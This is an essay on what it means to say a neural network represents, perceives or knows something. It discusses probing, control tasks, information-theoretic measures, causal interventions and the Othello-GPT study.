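# Whether AI systems represent, perceive or know, and in what senses

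## What the three words are applied to inside a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, often billions, that an automatic training process adjusts. Its makers choose the training procedure and the data, but not what the numbers come to do. Interpretability researchers try to find that out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes its "mechanistic" branch as the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. The survey also describes work from 2015 and 2016, well before today's chatbots, in which researchers inspected single units of earlier language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

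"Tracked" is a cautious verb, and the literature also uses bolder ones. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of a fixed width. One of their headings is "The Model Represents Character Count on a Continuous Manifold" (the manifold here is a smooth curve), and their abstract opens with the claim that language models "can perceive visual properties of text". Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal numbers, and called their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (LLM stands for "large language model"). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask whether anyone should take that title at face value.

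Each of these sentences can be read as three different claims. The heading about character count could be a claim about what Haiku keeps track of, which is the number of characters since the last line break rather than the number of words. It could also be a claim about how Haiku does this, using a curve, machinery that puts a point on the curve and machinery that uses the point. Or it could be a claim about an event, that the model is registering a count of 42 at this word of this document. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false. When nobody is using the model, for example, the machinery is still there in the stored numbers, but no counting is going on.

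With "perceive", the content would be the layout of the text, such as the line width and how much room is left on the current line. The mechanism would be the early stages of the model, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as responsible for "seeing" the input. But the everyday verb mostly describes a process, since a person perceives a wall while looking at it and not an hour later. "Knows" usually describes a lasting condition, since a person knows her own address even while asleep. Yet in Azaria and Mitchell's title, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", the the words "when it's lying" refer to something that happens during a particular statement. The title also attributes the knowledge to an internal state, where most people would attribute it to the model, and this raises a separate difficulty about whether a part can know something or only the whole can.

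### From text to numbers and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in text as a series of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model receives each one as an integer. Gurnee and colleagues stress how little information this gives the model. The integer for "aluminum" doesn't indicate how many letters the word has, and the model can't see a margin.

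The arithmetic inside is simple and there is a great deal of it. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, writes out the basic step for a plain network, in which units sit in layers and each unit computes its output from the outputs of the layer before:

*a*ₙ = *g*( Σₘ *w*ₙₘ *a*ₘ )

A unit multiplies each earlier output *a*ₘ by a weight *w*ₙₘ, adds up the results, and applies a simple function *g* to get its own output *a*ₙ. One common choice of *g* turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever text comes in. The outputs are called activations, and the network computes them afresh for every input. Much of the confusion about what a model "has in it" comes from not distinguishing weights from activations.

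A transformer adds some structure to this. For every token it keeps a running vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts out as a stored entry for that token, and then each layer reads it and adds something:

vector after the layer = vector before it + what the attention heads add + what the feed-forward block adds

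The feed-forward block works on each token position separately, with steps like the one Duede writes out. Attention heads move information between positions. One part of a head's weights determines which earlier positions it draws on, and another determines what it carries over. In Haiku, for example, when the line is nearly full, certain heads at the current word draw on the previous line break, and what they carry over gives later layers information about how much room remains.

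A language model has many internal states rather than a single one. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) uses notation with one vector for every layer and token position, counting the starting entries as layer 0. A seven-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore yields 231 vectors. A researcher who wants to read off what the model "internally" computes has to choose which to use, and the two common choices are the vector at the last token and an average over all the tokens of the response.

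One trip through all the layers is a forward pass. At the end, the model turns the last position's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding program converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token and appends it to the text. It then runs the model again on the longer text, usually reusing stored intermediate results for the earlier positions. A paragraph of generated text therefore takes dozens or hundreds of passes.

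The difference between a model's scores and its chosen words matters for whether we say it "knows" something. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) says that claims that models know more than they show have become common, and reports a test of one such claim. The model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were foils that differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model always answered yes, so it was right exactly half the time. Yet the margin between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions by validity at 0.887, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The answers alone would have suggested that the model could not tell valid conclusions from foils. But the information that distinguished them had reached the output scores and was lost only when the model's answer was chosen, which a search limited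 to the inner layers would have missed.

### Five terms and one tower

Suppose a model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and gives its highest score to "Paris", and researchers have traced how it produces that result.

The content of a representation is what it is about. It might be an object (the Eiffel Tower), a property (being in Paris) or a proposition, meaning something that can be true or false (that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris). Williams and colleagues take from the philosopher David Chalmers the point that generic talk of "features" hides these differences. The differences matter because a model might represent the tower and the city, and strongly associate the two, without representing the fact that the tower is in the city. It might even represent only which words tend to appear near each other. Williams and colleagues pose it as a research question whether language models represent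 more than that.

The vehicle is the internal item that carries the content. It could be a direction in the residual stream, meaning a fixed list of numbers *v*, as long as the stream's vector *h*, whose dot product with *h* is large at the token "Tower" whenever the text concerns something in Paris. The numbers themselves do not resemble Paris. Iwan Williams, the first author of the philosophy paper, had earlier compared vehicles to the lines on a map and contents to the territory, in a 2024 post called *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. A vehicle can also be a curve. For Haiku's character count, Gurnee and colleagues found one that twists through six dimensions of the residual stream, with neighbouring counts at neighbouring points.

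The representing mechanism is the vehicle together with the operations that write and read it. In the hypothetical example, a feed-forward block writes along *v* at "Tower", an attention head copies the result to "in", and later layers turn it into a high score for "Paris". If nothing read the vehicle, *v*·*h* would still be large for things in Paris, but the model's answer would not depend on it.

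On this pass *v*·*h* is large. This is an occurrent state, meaning it happens now, on this input. The direction *v* is not occurrent, because it stays the same across inputs while the value along it changes. The same is true of the curve in Haiku, since at each token the model's state is near only one point on it.

Finally, the model has a lasting disposition to produce "Paris" when asked about the tower. This is a standing state, which persists while the servers are idle and while the model is processing something unrelated. "The model knows where the Eiffel Tower is" most naturally attributes a state of this sort. An idle model has no activations, only weights that would produce some given a prompt, so the standing state is not a faint version of the occurrent one. We can get evidence about the standing state by quizzing the model with many differently worded prompts, while a measurement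 of *v*·*h* on one prompt is evidence about the occurrent state.

### Two uses of "representation"

One use of "representation" in machine learning is so broad that no experiment could show that a network lacks representations. The glossary of *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that helped set the agenda for mechanistic interpretability, defines a representation as the vector space formed by the activations of all neurons in a layer. By this definition every layer has a representation, even if its weights are random. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) also refers to "the vectors that serve as a network's representations". This usage is harmless when people only want a name for the numbers a network computes between input and output. Duede nevertheless prefers to call a network's internal operations "learned transformations", so that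 the choice of term leaves open whether they represent anything.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists require more of a representation. Williams and colleagues define representations as components of a system whose *function* is to encode information about things outside it and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A representation must therefore be able to explain behaviour, and it must also be able to be wrong. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate the second requirement with a brain state that is normally triggered by dogs but is also triggered by a horse in bad light. The횡horse case is an error only if the state means *dog* rather than *dog or badly lit horse*, and justifying that interpretation requires a theory of content. In the tower example, suppose the prompt is "Tokyo Tower is in", the direction *v* again takes a high value, and the model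 answers "Paris". On the loose use, there is just one more vector to report, whereas on the strict use, the model has falsely represented Tokyo Tower as being in Paris, and this explains the wrong answer.

Problems arise when researchers measure representation in the loose sense but draw conclusions about it in the strict sense. Landau and Keren find this problem in the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. For many pairs of inputs, researchers compute how similar a model's activations are for the two inputs, do the same in a second model, and check whether the two sets of similarities agree. Agreement increases as models improve, even between image models and text models, and Huh and colleagues propose that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that even if two systems sort inputs alike,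 this doesn't show what either system's states are about. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who argue that bigger models offer more room for chance agreement and who found that many of the reported effects disappeared once they corrected for it. Neither objection rules out the weaker claim that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures, and Landau and Keren do not dispute it.

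There is yet another sense in circulation, which applies to the trained network as a whole. A scale model of a bridge represents the bridge because its parts correspond to the bridge's parts, and one may ask whether a network represents its subject matter like that. Duede answers that it does, but only in the manner of a highly idealised model, because the evidence gives no general licence to match individual units or layers with individual aspects of the world. The work on Haiku is a counterweight, since there a particular internal curve does line up with a particular quantity. It is one well-chosen task, however, and Duede's claim was about what one may assume in general. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how *Use and usability* and its neighbouring fields

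 of meaning bear on the concept of representation in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, advises computer scientists to accept that there are several such concepts and to state which one they are using.

### Features in the model and features in the picture

The word "feature" has a similar history, with one meaning referring to the vehicle and the other to the content. Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside the network. In the same essay they describe a family of units as detecting "the same curve feature" in different orientations, and that feature is in the image. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mostly speak of features *of the input*, which the network represents as directions. They admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to give, and they offer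 three working definitions without committing to any.

The difference affects how features are counted. Olah and colleagues report a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Under their glossary, the neuron is one "polysemantic" feature, meaning a feature that responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues would call it a polysemantic neuron that responds to three unrelated features.

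The mathematics is tidier than the prose. Elhage and colleagues write the activation vector of a network with linear representations as a sum,

*x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

where each *W* is a direction in activation space and each *x* is the strength with which the corresponding property is present in the input. The property is the content, *W* is the vehicle, and the value of *x* on a given input belongs to the occurrent state. In ordinary speech all of them go by the name of "feature".

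Recent papers define "feature" in different ways. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines it as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists internal things that researchers call features (neurons, directions and components of circuits) and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Duede describes an older usage, in which features are the input and output variables, such as a person's height in centimetres. From here on, this report uses "feature" only for an internal direction or unit that an interpretability method has found, and "property" for what the feature responds to, in the world or in the text. In these terms, the InceptionV1 neuron is one feature that responds to three properties, but whether it *represents* any of them in the strict sense remains open.

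### Probes and interventions

Most of the evidence on such questions comes from two experimental tools. One is the probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a probe to Haiku's residual stream after an early layer, and it accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation in character count.

In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations during processing to see how this affects later processing and output. Gurnee and colleagues did this with Haiku, using a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long. They subtracted the average activation for that character count and added the average for a different count. By making this change within just six dimensions, they could change whether Haiku predicted a line break.

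## What it shows that a property can be read off the activations

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a language model's activations indicate if the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She collects ten thousand sentences, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones, and labels each. She runs the model on every sentence and records one vector each time, for example the residual stream after layer 12 at the last token. She sets aside two thousand of these vectors with their labels and trains a probe on the rest. The probe takes in a vector and outputs a probability for "singular" and one for "plural". Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the language model's, to give the correct labels high probabilities. She then tests the probe on the examples she set aside, because a large enough probe could memorise its training examples.

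### From test loss to bits

The usual score on the held-out pairs is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the probe gave to a pair's true label. A probe that always gives the true label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that always gives it 0.87 has a loss of about 0.2 bits.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses this loss to test whether activations carry information about a property. Write *Z* for the property and *h* for the recorded activation. Their mutual information is

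*I*(*Z*;*h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*h*)

*H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the property, which measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks at the activation. For a balanced yes/no property it is exactly 1 bit. *H*(*Z*|*h*) is the uncertainty left for an ideal guesser who sees the activation and knows precisely how likely each label is given that activation. Nobody can compute this directly, but no probe can beat the ideal guesser. As Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, spell out, a probe's expected loss equals *H*(*Z*|*h*) plus a term for how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and that term is never negative. Therefore

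*I*(*Z*;*h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − expected loss

If the probe for singular and plural has an expected loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about the property. (A test set only estimates the expected loss, so a small one can flatter the probe.)

A probe's loss sets only a lower bound on the information in the activations. A loss of 1 bit shows that the information is at least zero, which is always true, so a failed probe is not evidence that the information is missing. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector everywhere. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information about a word's part of speech than fastText's, since one could recover the word from them and look up its fastText vector. Yet in Finnish, their probes left 0.25 bits of uncertainty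 with BERT and only 0.19 with fastText, because they had too little training data to extract all the information in BERT's vectors.

Mutual information is also defined over a whole set of inputs. Harding points out that it makes no sense to ask how much of it a single activation carries, because one activation has no variation to measure. We therefore can't conclude from a result of 0.8 bits that the model represents "plural" on a particular sentence. The probe may assign "plural" a high probability for that sentence and still be wrong.

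### Why information is cheap

We could have predicted that the activations would carry information about the subject, because the model computes them from the sentence, which determines whether its subject is singular. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, computation can lose information but never add any, so no layer holds more information about a property of the input than the input itself does.

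The layers usually don't hold less information than the sentence, either. Pimentel and colleagues observed that if no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the two contain exactly the same information about syntax. They concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representations.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, different prompts produce different final vectors at the last token in the type of transformer behind today's chatbots. The distance between two prompts' vectors is such a smooth function of the model's weights that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a vanishingly thin set of them. It can't be zero for all weights, because one can construct weights that separate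 the two prompts. Random starting weights miss the thin set with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't move the model into it. In billions of comparisons on six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same vector. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at every position by trying out candidate tokens one position at a time. The proof doesn't cover activation functions with a kink, such as the one that turns negative numbers into zero, and rounding the numbers coarsely can give different prompts the same vector.

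The theorem holds before any training, so even in a network with random weights, the vector at the last token carries full information about whether a long multiplication in the prompt is correct. I doubt anyone would say that the network represents whether the multiplication is correct.

Any effect that depends reliably on its cause carries information about that cause, so information is easy to find outside neural networks too. *Use and usability* gives the examples of a heart rate, which carries information about a person's excitement, and green leaves, which carry information about past sunlight.

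A probe's success may be better explained by the information being easy to extract than by its mere presence. But this depends on the probe, since a powerful one may be doing the difficult computation itself.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they made a second task with the same words and tags, but gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence, for example. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to identify each word and learn its arbitrary tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the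 random one.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large one can learn almost any labelling of words. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3 per cent).

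The control also changed how the layers compared. A linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6 against 97.2 per cent, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get more of their accuracy from recognising individual words. Even when they replaced the layers that process context with untrained ones, a linear probe reached 96.3 per cent on the real tags, so high accuracy on its own is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

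Pimentel and colleagues later kept the idea of a control but disputed the interpretation. They argued that the best possible probe for the random task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. They recommended using the strongest probe available and comparing the representation with a simpler one. By that standard, BERT had only a small advantage over the simpler fastText. It did better on parts of speech in five of eleven languages, and on grammatical relations by at most 12 per cent.

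*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst method in the comparison, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't encode random labels, so any success on them must come from the probe. I think the paper is right to question this, because Hewitt and Liang's random tag is a function of the word, and activations that carry information about the word also carry information about its tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed for the probe. A probe that memorises the labels adds many bits to this total, so researchers no longer need to tune the probe's size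 by hand.

Current papers often design a control to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

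*Refit the Probe* (2026) removes more of the structure by shuffling labels between whole sequences. On parity (whether a string contains an even number of ones), its control probes stayed at 50 per cent accuracy while the real probes reached at least 99.97 per cent, so the probe's capacity to memorise can't explain that result.

Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, and take high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This seems too strong to me. High selectivity shows that this probe can extract the real property more easily than the control labels, but the activations may carry full information about both.

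### Information for a particular reader

Pimentel and colleagues called for a proper definition of "ease of extraction" and named one possible candidate. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by fixing a set *V* of predictors that the reader may use. The usable information from *h* to *Z* is

*I*ᵥ(*h*→*Z*) = *H*ᵥ(*Z*) − *H*ᵥ(*Z*|*h*)

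where *H*ᵥ(*Z*|*h*) is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in *V* can achieve when it sees *h*, and *H*ᵥ(*Z*) is the lowest without *h*. If *V* contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains only linear regressions, it is proportional to the share of variation that the regression explains.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between Shannon information and usable information with intercepted messages in code. The messages carry a lot of Shannon information about the enemy's plans, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting them adds no Shannon information but a lot of usable information. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't apply to usable information, because computation can create it.

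A layer of a network can make information usable by a linear probe when it wasn't before. Imagine two units that are each 0 or 1 at random, and a property that holds when exactly one of them is 1. Together the units determine the property, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. But no linear probe can get its loss below 1 bit, because neither unit alone is evidence for either answer and a weighted sum can't capture the combination. The linearly usable information is therefore zero. If the next layer computes a new unit that is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, a linear probe can recover the whole bit from that unit.

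Usable information also depends on direction, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes. In a language model, for example, computing activations from a prompt takes one forward pass, but recovering the prompt from the activations is hard. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), once we know that a unique answer exists, the remaining difficulty is computing it efficiently.

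Researchers usually choose *V* to be the linear functions because they want to know what information the rest of the model could use. Feed-forward units and attention heads both begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so if a linear probe can find a direction, a later unit could read it in one step. Harding calls such probes proxies for how the downstream system could decode the information, and leaves open which probes qualify.

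A linear probe is an imperfect proxy for what the rest of the network uses. Several later layers together can compute much more than a linear probe can, so a property that the probe cannot detect may still affect the output. And even if a later unit could read a property from a direction in the activations, its weights may not be set to do so.

### When the linear picture fits

Much of this practice is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that activations are sums of directions, like the sum Elhage and colleagues wrote down. In a small example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so the vector for "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. A linear probe is the right tool when the hypothesis holds and the concept vectors point in sufficiently different directions.

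A plain sum of word vectors can't represent word order, since "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. The paper fixes this by combining each word's vector with a vector for its role, such as subject or object, before adding. Giving every pairing of word and role, such as "cats as subject", its own separate vector would require an enormous number of vectors. With the paper's scheme, a linear operation can still recover which word fills which role, and the recovery is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent.

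Contents that don't fit on a single direction pose a different challenge. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and finds that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calculations such as counting forward from a given day. A line would fit weekdays poorly because it would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends.

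A linear probe can classify perfectly without revealing the shape of the vehicle. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the dot product with Wednesday's direction is 1 at Wednesday, about 0.62 at Tuesday and Thursday, and lower for the other days. A cutoff at 0.8 therefore picks out Wednesday perfectly, and a researcher might report a "Wednesday direction" without ever noticing the circle.

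The circle itself is disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests two explanations for why activations from ordinary text sometimes fall between two weekdays. The activations might lie partway round a ring, or the preceding words might have shifted the positions of all seven days together. The paper takes 32,799 text excerpts that end in a weekday, swaps in each of the seven days while keeping the earlier words, and subtracts the average of the seven vectors to remove any shared shift. A plot that looks like a ring can't distinguish the two explanations by itself. A linear probe could identify the day in either case.

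### Information, usefulness, format and use

A successful probe can therefore support several different claims. *Use and usability*, by Baker, Lange, Richmond and colleagues, helps separate them by distinguishing four aspects of an internal state. When a rat looks for food in a maze, a state in its brain *carries information* about the maze if the state depends statistically on something there. The information is *useful* if it bears on the rat's goals, as the position of the food does and the texture of the walls normally doesn't. It is in a *usable format* if later processing could extract it. The state is *actually used* if it affects later processing or what the rat does.

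A system's state can contain information that is hard to decode, useless for the task, or without any effect. The signals leaving the retina contain useful information about which object is in view, but a linear decoder can't extract it. Wall texture may be easy to decode but useless for the task. A state could even carry useful information in a convenient format and have no effect on anything.

Baker and colleagues then describe three levels at which researchers talk about representation. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. This lets a computer scientist study the mathematical properties of a hidden layer without first debating what representation is. But Level 1 can't account for misrepresentation. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the scene reaches for things in the wrong place, yet her visual states carry just as much information about where things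 are as anyone else's. Level 1 also doesn't single out one content, since a cell that responds to edges also carries information about object boundaries and textures. And it has trouble with imagined things, because a state can't depend on something that isn't there.

At Level 2 the information must also be useful for a goal, in a usable format, or both. Linear probing is a typical Level 2 method. It can show how a system *might* do something, and it allows for error, because a state can fail at the task the researcher has attributed to the system. But researchers who assume different tasks or decoders will find different representations, and Level 2 methods can't settle which assumptions are right or show that the system uses the state.

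Level 3 requires that the system use the state, which researchers typically test by intervening on it. Even a clear causal effect may not show what the state represents or in what format. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at them, but they still debate whether it represents food or small moving objects. Level 3 also leaves out states that will matter only later. For example, a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound may help her once she learns the language, although it has little effect on what she does now.

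A strong probe on its own gives Level 1 evidence, and a simple probe for a task-relevant property gives Level 2 evidence. Baker and colleagues insist that the higher levels are not more correct than the lower ones. For example, an engineer who wants to adapt a model to a new task needs to know what is available in its activations, whether or not the original model used it. Problems arise when someone measures at one level and draws conclusions at another. When Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference, some said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, and nobody reported the reverse.

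## What it shows that changing an activation changes the behaviour

Consider a network with just two internal units, *a* and *b*, whose output is

*y* = 3*a* + 0*b*

Suppose both units are +1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular. A probe given only *b* will identify the subject's number every time. But setting *b* to zero does not change *y*, because the output weight on *b* is zero. Setting *a* to zero moves *y* from 3 or −3 to 0. So the network uses only the copy of the information in *a*, although both units carry it.

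In this network anyone can see that from the formula. A large model has far too many weights between an activation and the output for anyone to work it out that way, so researchers have to intervene. Ablation removes part of the computation, for example by setting a unit to zero or to its average. Patching replaces an activation with one that the network computed on a different input. Steering adds a multiple of some direction to the activations, usually to push the output towards a particular topic or style.

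An ablation that changes nothing isn't conclusive either. If the output were the larger of *a* and an identical copy of it, deleting one would not change the output for a plural sentence, even though the network needs at least one of them. Harding warns that large models may contain back-up mechanisms of this kind.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding proposes that a set of activations represents a property if the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input. She takes these three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation, since different theories will combine them differently.

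A successful probe is her test for information. To test for use, a researcher reduces the information that an activation carries about the property, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the output gets worse. Write *g*(*h*) for the probabilities that a probe *g* assigns to the possible labels when it sees the activation *h*, and *h*′ for the activation after the change. The change counts as removing information if

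*H*(*g*(*h*′)) > *H*(*g*(*h*)) for every plausible reader *g*

*H* is again entropy, so every such probe's prediction of the label must become less certain. Predictions from probes for all other properties should stay roughly the same.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher shifts the activation so that every plausible probe's prediction moves closer to the true label, again leaving other properties alone, and checks whether the output improves. Harding's example is a version of BERT that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that BERT has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, the researcher would shift the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, and see whether BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong for that activation,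 even if a probe classified the word as a verb from the original activation.

### Removing one thing and nothing else

Both tests require knowing how the later layers decode the activation, and nobody does. Researchers have all the weights and can compute exactly what the later layers do to the numbers, but this doesn't tell them how those layers use information about nouns and verbs. Harding uses probes, the "plausible readers" above, to stand in for the later layers. These probes must be successful, as simple as they can be while still succeeding, and of a kind that the later layers could implement. Since nobody can train every such probe, she suggests training several and treating them as a sample. If the sample misses the way the later layers decode the property, an ablation may leave that information in place, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

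It is also hard to leave the rest of the activation unchanged, because the same values carry information about many properties. In "The man with the children waves at us", BERT should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose that it gives them equal probability after an ablation of grammatical number. BERT may have been using number, but the ablation may also have scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, and that could produce the same result.

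To guard against this, Harding recommends probing for rival properties before and after the change, and comparing the damage with what random changes of the same size cause. Real interventions will meet her conditions only approximately, so on her account representation comes in degrees. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, there may be no fact about which one the activation represents.

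Iterative null space projection, a well-known erasure method, trains a linear probe for a property, removes the part of every activation that the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. A nonlinear probe can still recover the property afterwards, so a later layer might too. The directions for different properties can also overlap, so the projection may erase some information about other properties. Williams and colleagues cite Harding's criticism of this method as a case where philosophy led to concrete advice about experiments.

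### Swapping states between two runs

Patching can test a more detailed hypothesis than ablation can, because it predicts which output should follow. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

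- *B*₁ = 1 if the first pair matches, otherwise 0
- *B*₂ = 1 if the second pair matches, otherwise 0
- answer yes if *B*₁ = *B*₂

Suppose someone claims that a trained network follows this algorithm and that a certain part of a hidden layer plays the role of *B*₂. An interchange intervention tests the claim with two inputs. In the first input, both pairs match, so *B*₁ and *B*₂ are 1 and the answer is yes. In the other, the second pair doesn't match, so *B*₂ is 0. The researcher runs the network on the first input but overwrites that part of the layer with the values it had on the other input. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives *B*₁ = 1 and *B*₂ = 0, so if the claim is right, the network should now answer no. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

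If the agreement is perfect for all the permitted changes, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols,

τ(network after change *i*) = algorithm after change ω(*i*)

where τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. It makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates first and intervenes on the algorithm.

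Geiger and his co-authors build a small network by hand in which *B*₂ is easy to find. One hidden unit computes the third input minus the fourth, another computes the fourth minus the third, and both turn negative results into zero. The two units are equal exactly when the third and fourth inputs are. *B*₂ is harder to find in networks that learn the task by training. In earlier work, Geiger and others couldn't find any group of units in such a network that behaved like *B*₂, but they found a match after rotating the axes of the hidden layer, so that each new axis was a weighted mix of the old units. Their method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the rotation until swaps along the new axes produce the algorithm's answers. It then scores the rotation on swaps it hasn't trained on.

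Harding points out that an interchange, which copies in the network's state from another input, corrects an error only if the network represented that other input properly. The inputs themselves can't guarantee this. An interchange also requires pairs of inputs that differ in one property and agree in all others. Such pairs are easy to construct for coloured shapes but much harder to find in ordinary language.

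### Othello-GPT

The best-known argument that uses interventions to show that a network represents its subject matter involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and a disc may change colour many times.

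Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square where a player can place a disc. It received only the sequences of moves, with no board, no rules and no indication of which squares are neighbours. Training reduced the rate at which its top prediction was an illegal move from 93.29 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the training data excluded every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of the game tree.

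They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4 per cent at the best layer, not much better than their 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7 per cent on the trained network but never below 25 per cent on the untrained one. The gap shows that the nonlinear probes weren't computing the board state by themselves.

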